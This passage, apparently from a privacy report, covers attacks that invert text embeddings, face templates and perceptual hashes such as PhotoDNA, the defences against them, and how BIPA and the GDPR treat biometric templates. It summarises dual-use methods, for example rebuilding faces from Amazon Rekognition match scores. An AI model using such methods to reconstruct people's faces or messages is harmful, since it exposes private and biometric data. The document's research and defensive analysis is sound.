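Rounding affects search quality even less than adding noise does. Seputis and Langerak stored each entry in 8 bits, which left search quality almost unchanged on five collections and cut vec2text's BLEU score by between a quarter and two-thirds. But their attack models had been trained on unrounded vectors, just as those in the 2023 noise test had been trained on vectors without noise. An attacker who knows about the defence can train on rounded or noisy vectors instead. Even after rounding, a vector with 768 entries of 8 bits has about 13 times the capacity needed to store a 32-token text.

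### Learned defences and secret transformations

*Eguard*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, describes a more elaborate defence, which passes each embedding through an extra network before storage to remove information an attacker could use. This network is trained to keep the vectors useful for a chosen task while reducing the mutual information between its output and the text, as estimated by another network. Against an attack model based on GPT-2, the share of tokens recovered fell from above 90% in most tests to about 5%. The protected vectors kept more than 98% of their original performance on tasks including sentiment analysis and question retrieval. In the same comparison, noise-based defences allowed attackers to recover more text and reduced accuracy more.

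These are the best results for any defence here, but the estimating network can only show that at least a certain amount of information remains. A low estimate may mean that little is left, or that the network failed to detect it. Liu and colleagues report that Eguard also withstands attackers who adapt to it, but this result covers particular attackers and does not guarantee protection against better ones. A useful search vector also cannot hide everything. If questions about insulin still land near leaflets about insulin, anyone who can embed text with the protected system can compare Anna's vector with a list of likely subjects.

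A firm could instead scramble its vectors with a secret rule, for example by shuffling the order of the entries. Shuffling every vector in the same way preserves all the cosine similarities, so search works exactly as before. The public encoder no longer produces matching vectors, so an attacker cannot buy millions of pairs. But Chen and colleagues found that shuffling lowered ALGEN's score on ada-002 only from 38 to 34, and multiplying the vectors by a secret matrix lowered it only to 32. Both operations are linear, so the fitted matrix W undoes the scrambling and converts the vectors in one step. The secret therefore protects the database only until the attacker obtains about a thousand texts with their scrambled vectors.

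### Encryption and access control

Encrypting the database protects the data if a disk or backup is stolen, without reducing search quality. But the server usually has to decrypt the vectors to compare them, so an intruder on the running server, or an employee with access, can still copy them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the server calculate similarities on encrypted vectors. Morris and colleagues cite a scheme by Donggyu Kim, Garam Lee and Sungwoo Oh for text embeddings. The calculations are much slower than ordinary arithmetic, which is a serious drawback when each search compares a question with millions of documents.

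Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the same access controls and retention periods as the text behind them. They did not test this, but it works regardless of the attacker's method, because every attack above begins with a copy of the vectors. A clinic that promises to delete Anna's question after 30 days should therefore delete the question's embedding on the same day. Limiting access to the encoder helps less, because an attacker can usually open an account with the same provider and may have finished querying the encoder before stealing anything.

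### Longer texts and unknown encoders

The most striking results are limited to single sentences and an encoder that the attacker can identify and run. Many databases store passages of several hundred tokens, but Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128. On news articles cut to that length, vec2text got only about half the words right, and exact recovery had already dropped to 8% at 81 tokens. Their title reasonably describes what happens to a sentence, but nobody has shown that it holds for longer passages.

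However, much of the sensitive material in these databases is short. Search queries, chat messages and a chatbot's notes about its users are often a sentence long, and firms also create short texts when they split documents into small pieces for more precise search. Partial recovery can also do harm. The words "insulin" and "half-marathon" alone would reveal the sensitive part of Anna's question.

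The objection about encoders is weaker. As Morris and colleagues note, firms tend to use the same few large models, and the number of entries in a vector narrows down which one. A private encoder would probably stop a thief who had only the vectors from recovering the exact text, but vec2vec suggests that the thief could still learn what many of the texts were about. This is enough reason to treat embeddings of personal messages as personal data, even if most long documents cannot be recovered word for word.

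### Redacting the text first

A firm can also remove sensitive details before it computes the embedding. No attack can extract a name that the encoder never received, although a language model may guess one. The original hospital notes, for example, contained no patient names, so researchers had to insert invented ones before vec2text could recover any. Noise, rounding and learned defences, by contrast, all depend to some extent on what the attacker tries.

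Redaction is therefore the better choice for details that search does not need, such as passwords, card numbers and, in many systems, names. Removing them barely affects search quality, but redaction works only if the software finds every instance, and it can easily miss a misspelt name or a password in the middle of a sentence. Redaction helps much less with details that search needs. If the clinic removes "insulin" and "half-marathon" from Anna's question, the chatbot cannot find the right leaflet. If it removes only her name, the embedding still reveals that somebody who takes insulin wants to run a race, and the database may well store her account number next to the embedding.

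## Face templates and image hashes

A clinic can add a little noise to the embedding of Anna's question and the search will still work, but her face template must still distinguish her from everyone else, whatever defence the photo service adds.

### From picture to match

A recognition system aligns the picture after it finds Anna's face and before it computes her template. It locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the face so that these landmarks fall in standard positions.

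At enrolment, the system stores the template next to an identifier such as an account number. It turns later pictures into templates in the same way. To unlock Anna's phone, the system compares the new template only with her stored one (verification). To name a stranger in a crowd, it compares the new template with every one in the database (identification).

Two pictures of the same person never give exactly the same template, because the light, angle and expression vary, so the system needs a cut-off for how similar two templates must be to count as a match. Suppose an engineer tests a cut-off on ten pairs of pictures. The five pairs showing the same person score 0.92, 0.81, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.38, and the five showing different people score 0.47, 0.31, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05.

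| Cut-off | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.40 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No cut-off removes both kinds of error, so the operator has to decide which is worse. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person. According to *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026), the US standards agency NIST reports results at a false match rate of one in a million. At that rate, a search comparing Anna with a million strangers would wrongly match her with about one of them.

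Cut-offs do not carry over from one network to another. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) set the cut-off at a cosine of about 0.11 for two modern networks, ArcFace and AdaFace, because the two error rates were equal at that value on its validation pictures. With that cut-off, the engineer's system above would accept four of the five wrong pairs.

### Why a stolen template is worse than a stolen password

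Someone whose face template is stolen can't choose a new face the way they could choose a new password. According to *DiffMI* (2025), many operators still treat templates as safe to store, transmit or show to clients because the numbers look nothing like a picture.

Anna can also use a different password for every site, but her face is the same on all of them. If her gym and a dating app use the same recognition network, a thief with both databases can compare the templates directly and connect her two accounts. If they use different networks, the templates will not match. However, well-trained face networks largely agree on how similar any two faces are, and Kim and colleagues rely on this in their attack. A thief who can run both networks could put public photographs through each and train a converter between the two kinds of template.

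### Rebuilding a face

In 2018, Mai and colleagues trained a network called NbNet to turn face templates back into pictures. Kim and colleagues list its success rate as 95.2%, at a cut-off that accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people as matches. Early reconstructions were blurry, which helped defenders because some systems check for fake faces before trying to recognise anyone.

The converter idea has since produced much more realistic faces. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) started with an existing image generator that generates faces from one particular network's embeddings. They ran public photographs through both that network and the target network, then trained a small model to convert the target's templates into embeddings the generator accepts. The attacker needs a stolen template and the ability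 to run the target network on pictures, but not its weights. Each face takes about 2.6 seconds to generate.

Han and colleagues attacked templates of 1,000 celebrity portraits that the converter had never seen, and tested the rebuilt faces on four other recognition systems. For one target network, an average of 83.7% of the faces passed as the original person, and for another, 77.2%. The rate for the first target ranged from 65.7% on the hardest system to 99.2% on the easiest. Without the converter, only 7.5% passed.

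These rates are for sharp portraits and a lenient cut-off, which accepts one in a hundred wrong pairs. On smaller, lower-quality photographs, the average fell from 83.7% to 63.3%. A bank with a stricter cut-off would presumably reject more of the fakes.

Han and colleagues also attacked four recognition systems designed to protect privacy by disguising the picture before the network processes it. Rebuilt faces passed 83% to 84% of the time for three of them and 68% for the fourth. The disguise hides the photograph from whoever runs the network, but the template must still identify the person, which is all the attack needs. Splitting a template between servers helps more, but when the attacker had less than 30% of the template's numbers, about a third of the rebuilt faces still passed one of the test systems.

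The generator that rebuilds a face from a template invents the hair, lighting and background, so nobody could learn from the rebuilt image that Anna was wearing a charity shirt in the original photograph. But a thief who has the image no longer needs the network that made the template, because people can view a picture and other systems can process it.

### Attacks without a stolen template

Kim and colleagues needed no stolen template at all. Their target was Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that compares a submitted picture with an enrolled face and returns a confidence score. They sent it 100 carefully chosen faces. Let xᵢ be the template of face i in the attacker's own network, and y the unknown template that this network would give the enrolled person. Each score, once converted to a cosine, gives an approximate equation:

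sᵢ ≈ xᵢ · y

A hundred equations do not fully determine a template with several hundred entries. Kim and colleagues therefore chose faces that cover the main ways in which people's templates vary, solved for the best estimate of y, and used an inversion network to generate a face from it. On a standard set of photographs, 92.8% of the generated faces passed at a confidence of 99, the level Amazon recommends for police use. Against open-source systems with a false match rate of one in a million, between 33% and 89% passed.

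A strict cut-off for matches is a weak defence if the service reveals its scores. Returning only "match" or "no match" gives an attacker less information, and a limit well below 100 attempts would stop this version of the attack.

### Irreversible, unlinkable, renewable

ISO (2022), the international standards organisation, covers the protection of templates in ISO/IEC 24745. Researchers usually test protection schemes against three aims in it, which *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) defines roughly as follows:

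- **Irreversible:** nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original embedding from the protected template.
- **Unlinkable:** nobody can match protected templates of the same person across two systems.
- **Renewable:** after a leak, the operator can issue a new protected template from the same face.

Cancellable templates are meant to achieve these aims by transforming the embedding with secret settings for each user. One such scheme, PolyProtect, takes a few entries at a time, raises each to a secret power, multiplies it by a secret coefficient and adds up the results. If two entries are 0.6 and 0.8, with powers 2 and 1 and coefficients 3 and −2, the stored number is 3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.8 = −0.52. Many other pairs of entries also give −0.52, so the stored number does not reveal which pair Anna had. After a leak, the operator picks new powers and coefficients.

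Making PolyProtect templates harder to reverse makes recognition less accurate. In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025), PolyProtect turned 512 entries into 74 numbers when the groups of entries did not overlap and into 506 when they overlapped as much as possible. More overlap keeps recognition more accurate, but with 506 stored numbers, an attacker who learns the secrets has almost as many equations as unknowns.

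Han and colleagues trained their attack directly on protected templates. Against PolyProtect, half the rebuilt faces passed the easiest test system, but only 6% to 15% passed the other three. Against MLP-Hash, which scrambles embeddings with a random network, between 55% and 82% passed. But Han and colleagues gave every user the same random seed, while the scheme's designers intended each user to have a separate one. The MLP-Hash result therefore shows what happens when an operator reuses a seed, and is weak evidence about the scheme with separate seeds.

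Encrypted matching stores the whole face embedding in encrypted form. In *IDFace* (2025), one server holds the encrypted templates and another holds the key. The encryption is randomized, so two encryptions of the same template can't be linked, and templates are easy to renew. A thief who copies only the database learns nothing useful. As with encrypted text embeddings, the drawback is that matching is slower.

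Very short templates need little storage and can be compared quickly, but matching them is less accurate. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) describes a smart card that stores a face in 64 bits and returns only a yes or no. In a small test with 55 people, it recognised 83.6% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1%, and 70.9% at a stricter rate of 0.1%.

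None of these schemes stops the operator from matching Anna's face whenever the system runs. They also do little against attacks that use the system's answers, like the one on Rekognition. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* describes its attack results as applying to any protection that preserves recognition accuracy, including homomorphic encryption.

### Recognising an image without keeping it

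Services that look for known child abuse images store perceptual hashes of them, because they cannot simply keep the images for comparison. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that near-identical images get near-identical codes. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work, since changing one pixel changes the whole code.

To hash an image, software typically shrinks it to a standard size, often converts it to grey, and turns simple features, such as the change in brightness across each part, into a code. It then compares images by how much their codes differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one bit out of eight, or 12.5%. Meta's PDQ produces 256 bits, Apple's NeuralHash produces 96, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA produces 144 one-byte numbers, or 1,152 bits. More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, according to a European Commission report quoted in *Breaking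 Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026).

The same report gives PhotoDNA's false positive rate as no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation of how he had reached it. They found unmodified, clearly different images with very similar PhotoDNA codes after hashing between about 25,000 and 131,000 images, depending on the cut-off. A set of 131,000 images contains more than eight billion pairs, so such matches are still rare per comparison. But a large platform makes far more comparisons, because it checks billions of uploads against a long list. A person should therefore review a match before anyone acts on it.

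### What inversion recovers from a hash

A PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits, slightly more than the 1,024 in Anna's face template. The template encodes what distinguishes one person from another, because the model that produced it was trained to keep that information, whereas the hash encodes the arrangement of light and dark in an image, so reconstructions from them differ too.

Microsoft said that a PhotoDNA hash could not be used to recreate an image. In *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), Athalye used a leaked copy of the software to train a neural network on images and their hashes. From a hash, the network produced 100-by-100-pixel images that showed rough body shapes and faces. Athalye picked most of the published examples for quality, and the network did best when its training images resembled the target.

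Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about how much it matters that images can be partly reconstructed from their hashes. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct images from PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and the simpler aHash. Training their image generator on only 1,000 celebrity portraits took 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The reconstructions often showed the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and they concluded that services should treat hashes almost as carefully as the images.

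Their measurements support this much better for PhotoDNA than for PDQ. Reconstructions from PDQ hashes matched the originals on an average of 54.8% of PDQ bits, while two unrelated codes would match on about half by chance. Hawkes and colleagues ignore this baseline when they interpret a score of 50% as half the image's features being right. Even the best PDQ reconstruction differed from its original in 30% of bits, far more than an edited copy normally would. PhotoDNA reconstructions scored 87% when compared with the originals using aHash, although even unrelated portraits would score fairly well because they share a layout.

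Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tried to invert hashes with a different network, using handwritten digits, celebrity faces and a varied set of photographs. Inversion failed on the varied photographs. It partly worked on digits and faces, but only for PhotoDNA hashes, and the rebuilt faces were too poor to identify anyone. Flipping a random 10% of a hash's bits made the reconstruction much worse. But ordinary edits also change up to about 10% of bits, so flipping that many would use up much of the tolerance that lets a hash match an edited copy.

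*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes a better attack than the network that failed. It gives a mathematical description of PhotoDNA whose output matched the real function's on a large set of test images. With this formula, an attacker can search directly for an image that produces a given hash, without relying on what a network has learned about typical faces. The search recovered the rough shapes in varied images, which disproves the claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible. The paper also describes attacks that evade detection and forge matches. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the paper's attacks affect the version in use.

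### Asking victims for a hash

Take It Down, a service of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), helps people remove sexual images taken of them before they turned 18. The victim selects the picture, and the website computes a PDQ hash on the victim's device. Only the hash goes to NCMEC, which shares it with platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports.

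NCMEC tells users that images "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values". Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 to dispute this and received no reply. The statement fits the evidence on PDQ better than their paper suggests, but nobody has shown that recovering an image from a PDQ hash is impossible. The statement would be wrong for PhotoDNA, which a similar service for adults uses alongside PDQ.

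Hawkes and colleagues advise victims to submit a hash only if the picture is already online or they have serious reason to expect it to be soon. A teenager facing blackmail meets that condition, and the risk that someone steals the hash and reconstructs a vague image is much smaller than the risk that the blackmailer posts the real one. The advice matters more for people who want to report pictures as a precaution, since their hashes may sit on many companies' servers without ever matching anything.

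The number of companies that match hashes is also growing. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online-safety regulator, told platforms to have hash matching for illegal intimate images in place by 30 September or prove that their other systems curb the spread of such images.

Private set intersection could spare victims most of this exposure. It is a cryptographic protocol that compares two lists and reveals only the entries they share, so a platform would learn a victim's hash only if it already stored a matching picture. Existing versions are slow for platforms with billions of images. Hawkes and colleagues knew of no version suited to this case, in which victims supply a short list, each platform holds a huge one, and NCMEC acts as the intermediary. They left building one to future work.

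## How biometric law separates the template from the photograph

A photo service that stores Anna's finish-line picture owes her nothing under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law. If the service computes a face template from the picture and keeps it, it may have to give her written notice and a consent form, and may have to pay her $1,000 or more if it doesn't. Few laws distinguish so sharply between source data and a derived representation, and judges have disagreed about the boundary since the first lawsuits in 2015.

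### Two definitions

The Illinois General Assembly passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, whose customers paid in shops with their fingerprints. Myers (2025) writes in *The Death of Plain Meaning* that the company was trying to sell its customers' data, which a buyer could trace to their bank accounts.

BIPA protects two kinds of data. One is the "biometric identifier", which means a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". The definition excludes photographs, among other things.

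"Biometric information" is any information based on a person's biometric identifier and used to identify that person, however a company converts or stores it. But the term doesn't cover information "derived from" anything that the definition of "biometric identifier" excludes.

The Act seems to both cover and exclude a template computed from a photograph. The template can be described as a scan of face geometry, which is a biometric identifier, or as information derived from a photograph, which the second definition excludes. Most face recognition starts from an image, so the Act's reach depends heavily on which description is right.

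### Templates made from photographs

Lindabeth Rivera had no Google Photos account. She alleged that someone else's phone had uploaded about eleven pictures of her to the service, and that Google had scanned them to create a template of her face. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a biometric identifier must come directly from a person, as when someone sits for a scan, and that anything computed from a photograph does not count.

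In *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (Chang, 2017), Edmond Chang, a federal judge in Illinois, rejected this argument. The first definition lists kinds of measurement without specifying a method. Inked and digital fingerprints are both fingerprints, and Chang saw no reason to treat a scan of a photograph differently from a scan of a live face. The words "based on" and "derived from" appear only in the second definition, which Chang read as preventing companies from escaping the Act by converting a scan into something else, such as a mathematical representation. Under this reading, the photograph exclusion still has an effect, because a company that stores photographs without measuring the faces in them does not violate the Act.

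Myers argues that Google was right and that judges have stretched the text to reach fair results. She proposes that legislators expand the definitions to include photographs that can yield biometric data. The second definition gives her some support. But iris scanners also work from images of the eye, so excluding everything computed from an image would cast doubt on the coverage of iris scans, which the Act names. Myers accepts that someone could make this argument about iris scans taken from existing images. Other judges have sided with Chang, including in a case against Onfido, which compares people's photographs of themselves with their driving licences.

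Chang had to assume that Rivera's description of the technology was accurate, but left open whether the evidence would support it. He never ruled on that question. In a second opinion in *Rivera v. Google, Inc* (Chang, 2018), he dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury.

### Data that can identify someone

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature converted each face into a string of numbers called a face signature. It then compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition. Facebook made these templates only for its users and deleted every signature immediately, whether or not it found a match.

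In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nelson, 2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers people who have no relationship with the company, because it protects the data of "a person" as well as "a customer". The court disagreed with a district judge who thought it unreasonable to make Facebook obtain consent from strangers.

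Zellmer still lost, because Judge Ryan Nelson held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone and found that face signatures could not. He reasoned that this is what the word "identifier" ordinarily means and that every item on the Act's list is unique to a person. The main evidence about face signatures was a declaration by Gary McCoy, a Facebook product manager, that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature and that non-users were anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer responded that a signature could predict age and gender, but Nelson pointed out that knowing someone's gender only halves the number of candidates.

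This finding treats inversion and matching as the same thing. A company can match faces without reconstructing them, as Facebook did when it used signatures to suggest its users' names. Zellmer's signature did not lead to his name because Facebook had no template of him and deleted the signature within a fraction of a second. Those are good reasons to think that he suffered little harm, but they do not show that the signature could not have identified him. McCoy's statement about reverse-engineering would also be wrong if applied to face embeddings in general, since researchers had rebuilt faces from other networks' templates by 2018. Zellmer's evidence, as the opinion describes it, did not address either point.

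Nelson could have decided the case on narrower grounds. He left open whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it. Ruling that it does not would have protected Facebook without casting doubt on the status of stored templates. In 2019 the same court had allowed Facebook users to sue over stored templates in *Patel v. Facebook*.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not bind Illinois courts. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, was unsure how much influence the opinion would have, noting that the Ninth Circuit is not usually the leading authority on an Illinois statute.

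### Hashes of whole pictures

Four days before that ruling, a federal judge in Illinois also decided that biometric identifiers must be able to identify people. Mark Martell had uploaded a picture of himself to X, which checked it with the image-hashing software PhotoDNA. He claimed that hashing a picture of a face requires scanning the face's geometry.

In *Martell v. X Corp*, Judge Sunil Harjani of the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the complaint but allowed Martell to try again. Martell had alleged no facts to suggest that PhotoDNA measured his face, and its hash might be just a record of the whole picture. Harjani contrasted Martell's complaint with Rivera's, which described a template of her facial measurements.

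The result fits how PhotoDNA works, since a hash of one picture of Anna would not help a company recognise her in a new one. Attacks that partly reconstruct images from hashes do not change that result, because even a perfect reconstruction would be a photograph, which BIPA excludes.

Treating these hashes as biometric data would also make it harder to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a platform could hardly get written consent from the children in the pictures before checking them. In *Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?*, Goldman (2024) hoped the suit would fail, partly because regulators might respond to weaker detection with draconian rules for the whole internet.

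### Who must be able to identify the person?

If BIPA covers only data that can identify someone, its reach depends on who must be able to make the identification. Nelson's opinion supports two answers. It approves an earlier ruling that face scans count if they "could be used to identify a person", which suggests that anyone's ability is enough, and the law firm Mintz (2024) reads the opinion this way. But much of McCoy's declaration concerned what Facebook itself could do, which suggests that the company holding the data must be able to identify the person.

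In *Identifiable to Whom?*, Ferrero reviewed the later cases and found that the lower courts citing the ruling had all required the company itself to be able to identify the person. The outcome then depends on what else the company knows. In an earlier case that took the same approach, customers who had passport photographs taken at CVS, a pharmacy chain, at first lost because they had not alleged that CVS could connect their face scans to their names. The court let them continue after they amended the complaint to add that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the shop. In a suit over Meta's face filters, it was enough that users had created accounts and supplied their children's names. Some other federal judges in Illinois have rejected the requirement that the data uniquely identify someone.

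The narrower reading protects people poorly when their templates are later linked to their names. Suppose a shop's cameras make a template of every visitor, and Anna is number 4817. The shop does not know her name, so on this reading BIPA does not apply. A year later the shop merges with a gym chain that has named photographs of its members. Staff run those photographs through the shop's recognition network and match Anna to visitor 4817, which links her name to a year of recorded visits. BIPA requires consent before collection, but on the narrower reading nobody needed Anna's consent until after the shop had collected her template. A thief who stole the templates could also identify visitors using named photographs from social media, provided he could run the network.

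On the broader reading, the shop needs Anna's consent from her first visit. Ferrero favours this reading and considers the objection that it would expose companies to excessive liability. The median class in a BIPA case brought by consumers of digital services has 63,450 members, so $1,000 each would total more than $63 million. She replies that BIPA allows damages only for negligent, reckless or intentional violations, that judges can reduce them, and that companies can usually avoid liability by asking for consent. A 2024 amendment also limits each person to one award when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric by the same method.

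The Northern District of Illinois raised a different objection in Martell's case, that a business cannot notify somebody it cannot identify. This is a serious problem when the person appears in a friend's photograph, but less so for a shop, which can ask visitors for consent at the door without knowing their names.

The broader reading would cover almost every template made by a working recognition network, since somebody nearly always has a named picture of the person. That seems reasonable for data meant to recognise people. It would still leave out software that only locates the eyes and mouth, for example to place a filter or detect that a driver is falling asleep. Ferrero also hopes that companies will adopt technologies like Facebook's face signatures, which she accepts cannot identify anyone. But Zellmer was protected because Facebook deleted his signature. If Facebook had kept it,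 somebody could presumably have linked it to him later.

### Templates that stay on the phone

In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, phone owners sued over the gallery app that groups pictures by face. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided the case on 7 August 2026. The judges assumed without deciding that the app's templates were biometric data under BIPA. They considered whether Samsung had possessed or collected the templates, which under Illinois case law requires some control over the data.

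The phone owners argued that Samsung controlled the data because it decided what the app computed and where it stored the results, and because users could not turn the feature off. The Seventh Circuit held that controlling the software is different from controlling the data. The owners had not alleged that the templates left their phones, or that Samsung could access, change or use them. The judges compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a subject's outline, who does not control the portraits that customers draw. Samsung had offered to back up users' photographs on its servers, but the judges would not infer that the templates went there too.

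An Illinois federal court had accepted similar allegations against Apple in 2021, while other courts had agreed with Samsung's position. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) advises companies to keep biometric data on users' devices where they can, and to give up any ability to access it. The Seventh Circuit's ruling binds the federal trial courts that handle most BIPA cases.

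This incentive is sensible because, if the templates stay on millions of separate phones, there is no central database for a thief to copy or for Samsung to link with other records. The consent rule can also still work if the design changes, since an update that sent the templates to Samsung would presumably be a new act of collection that required consent first. However, customers may struggle to find out what the software does. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that companies know much more about their own systems, but still required plaintiffs to allege specific facts before they could demand internal documents.

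The ruling also leaves open whether users collect the templates of people they photograph. If Samsung does not collect Anna's template when her friend photographs her, perhaps the friend does. BIPA applies to "any individual" as well as to companies, so in theory the friend might need Anna's written consent. Chang considered a similar problem in 2017 and suggested that courts might find that ordinary users of photo software do not "collect" the data, or do not owe damages because they were not negligent.

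### Rules that also reach the photograph

The GDPR avoids this problem by exempting purely personal or household activity. Unlike BIPA, it also protects the photograph, which is personal data if someone can identify Anna from it.

Stricter rules apply to biometric data, which Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification. The article confusingly gives "facial images" as an example. Under Recital 51, in the law's explanatory introduction, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Storing a person's photograph therefore falls under the ordinary rules. If a service computes a template from the photograph to recognise that person, Article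 9 prohibits the processing unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

BIPA leaves open who must be able to identify the person, but the GDPR addresses this. Recital 26 considers the means that the data's holder or somebody else is reasonably likely to use, including singling the person out. A shop therefore could not rely merely on not knowing visitor 4817's name. The word "reasonably" excludes far-fetched ways of linking the data, which would count under a rule based on what anyone could possibly do.

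American states differ on whether biometric law covers photographs and the data derived from them. Washington's 2017 law excludes both, as Myers notes, and Google wanted a similar reading of BIPA. California's definition includes images from which someone can extract a template. JD Supra's *Is the CCPA's definition of "biometric information" broader* compares that definition with BIPA's.

| Law | Photograph of a face | Template computed from it |
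|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | Excluded | Generally covered, though many courts require that it can identify someone |
| Washington, 2017 law | Excluded | Excluded |
| California, consumer privacy law | Covered as biometric data if it can yield a template and the company uses it, or intends to, to establish identity | Covered if the company uses it, or intends to, to establish identity |
| EU, GDPR | Covered by the ordinary rules if the person is identifiable | Covered by stricter rules if used to identify the person uniquely |

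Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban depends on both how a company gathers the images and what kind of database it builds, so Clearview AI, whose method closely matches the banned practice, could not comply by adding noise to its templates or by arguing that it did not know people's names. The ban does not cover a company that scrapes the same images to train an image generator, or one that builds a recognition database from photographs its customers upload. Other laws, including the GDPR, may still apply to both.

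### Voice and neural data

The distinction between a recording and a measurement also applies to voices. Chang observed that a journalist who records an interview without making a voiceprint does not violate BIPA. In a case against McDonald's, customers alleged that an automated ordering system analysed features of their voices, such as pitch, and used the data to identify individuals. The court accepted that this could amount to collecting voiceprints. By the same reasoning, a meeting tool that only transcribes speech should fall outside the Act, but one that stores measurements of each voice to recognise the speaker at the next meeting would probably fall within it.

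Laws on neural data raise a different problem, because the main worry is often what the data reveals about someone's mind. In 2024 California added neural data to the sensitive information that its consumer privacy law protects. The law defines neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A headset's recording of Anna's brain activity is therefore neural data, but an app's guess from her typing that she is depressed is not, even if the guess is more accurate than anything the headset could provide. Other parts of California's law, including its rules on health information, may still cover the guess.

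The exclusion keeps the category from covering every guess about what someone thinks or feels. But it also means that two companies with the same information about Anna's mood can have different duties, depending on how they got it. Myers lists depression, chronic pain and drug use among the things eye tracking can reveal. A company that inferred these from a car camera could argue that it had no neural data, since it had measured only eye movements.

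Colorado also began protecting neural data in 2024, but only as part of a wider category of biological data that companies use, or intend to use, for identification. A headset maker that records brain activity only to estimate a known customer's mood could argue that this protection does not apply. The limit resembles the one Nelson found in BIPA. It suits brain data poorly because the company may already know who is wearing the headset.

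### Attaching duties to the template

BIPA does not restrict ordinary photography. Anna's friend can share the finish-line picture, and a newspaper can print it, without a consent form. A company's duties begin when it gains the ability to recognise her, and they continue if it deletes the picture but keeps the template. The company must destroy the template once it has served its original purpose or within three years of Anna's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. BIPA also bars companies from selling biometric data, even with the person's consent, although they may disclose it with consent.

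No such ban applies to the photographs. Ferrero describes a suit filed in December 2024 against Photobucket, a photo-sharing site whose terms allowed it to license users' pictures so that others could extract physical features from them. The plaintiffs allege that it sold biometric data to AI developers. If it sold only pictures and the buyers computed the templates, then under Chang's reasoning the buyers would have the duty to obtain consent, and the people in the pictures might never learn who the buyers were. The GDPR would apply to the sale as well as to the templates.

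The words "scan of face geometry" also fit modern templates badly. Software that measures the distance between someone's eyes literally scans geometry, but may be unable to recognise anyone. Modern software can recognise people very well using an embedding, though none of the embedding's numbers corresponds to a distance on the face. McCoy made a similar point about Facebook's signatures, and Ferrero treats it as a reason why BIPA does not cover them. Companies can repeat the argument whenever engineers change the method. The GDPR's definition is less vulnerable to it because it depends on whether the processing allows identification, whatever the numbers measure.

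A better definition of a template would not protect Anna from inferences made without one. BIPA would not apply to the photo service's guess that she has diabetes, because the software based that guess on the logo on her shirt.

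## Membership inference: who was in the data

Unlike a face template or a user profile, a table of averages or a model trained on thousands of people's records does not describe any particular person. Even so, a 2008 paper showed that publishing averages from a genetic study could reveal who had taken part, contrary to what geneticists had long assumed.

### Published gene frequencies

To find genes that contribute to a disease, researchers compare people who have it with people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter. Many studies published the average for each group, such as "42% of copies at this position have the letter A". *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone with a person's genetic data could use these averages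 to find out whether that person was in the group.

Anna has two copies of each position, so her own frequency of the letter A is 0, 0.5 or 1. Call this Yⱼ for position j. Let Mⱼ be the average in the study group and Pⱼ the average in a reference population with similar ancestry. The test measures how much closer Anna is to the study group than to the reference population:

Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Pⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

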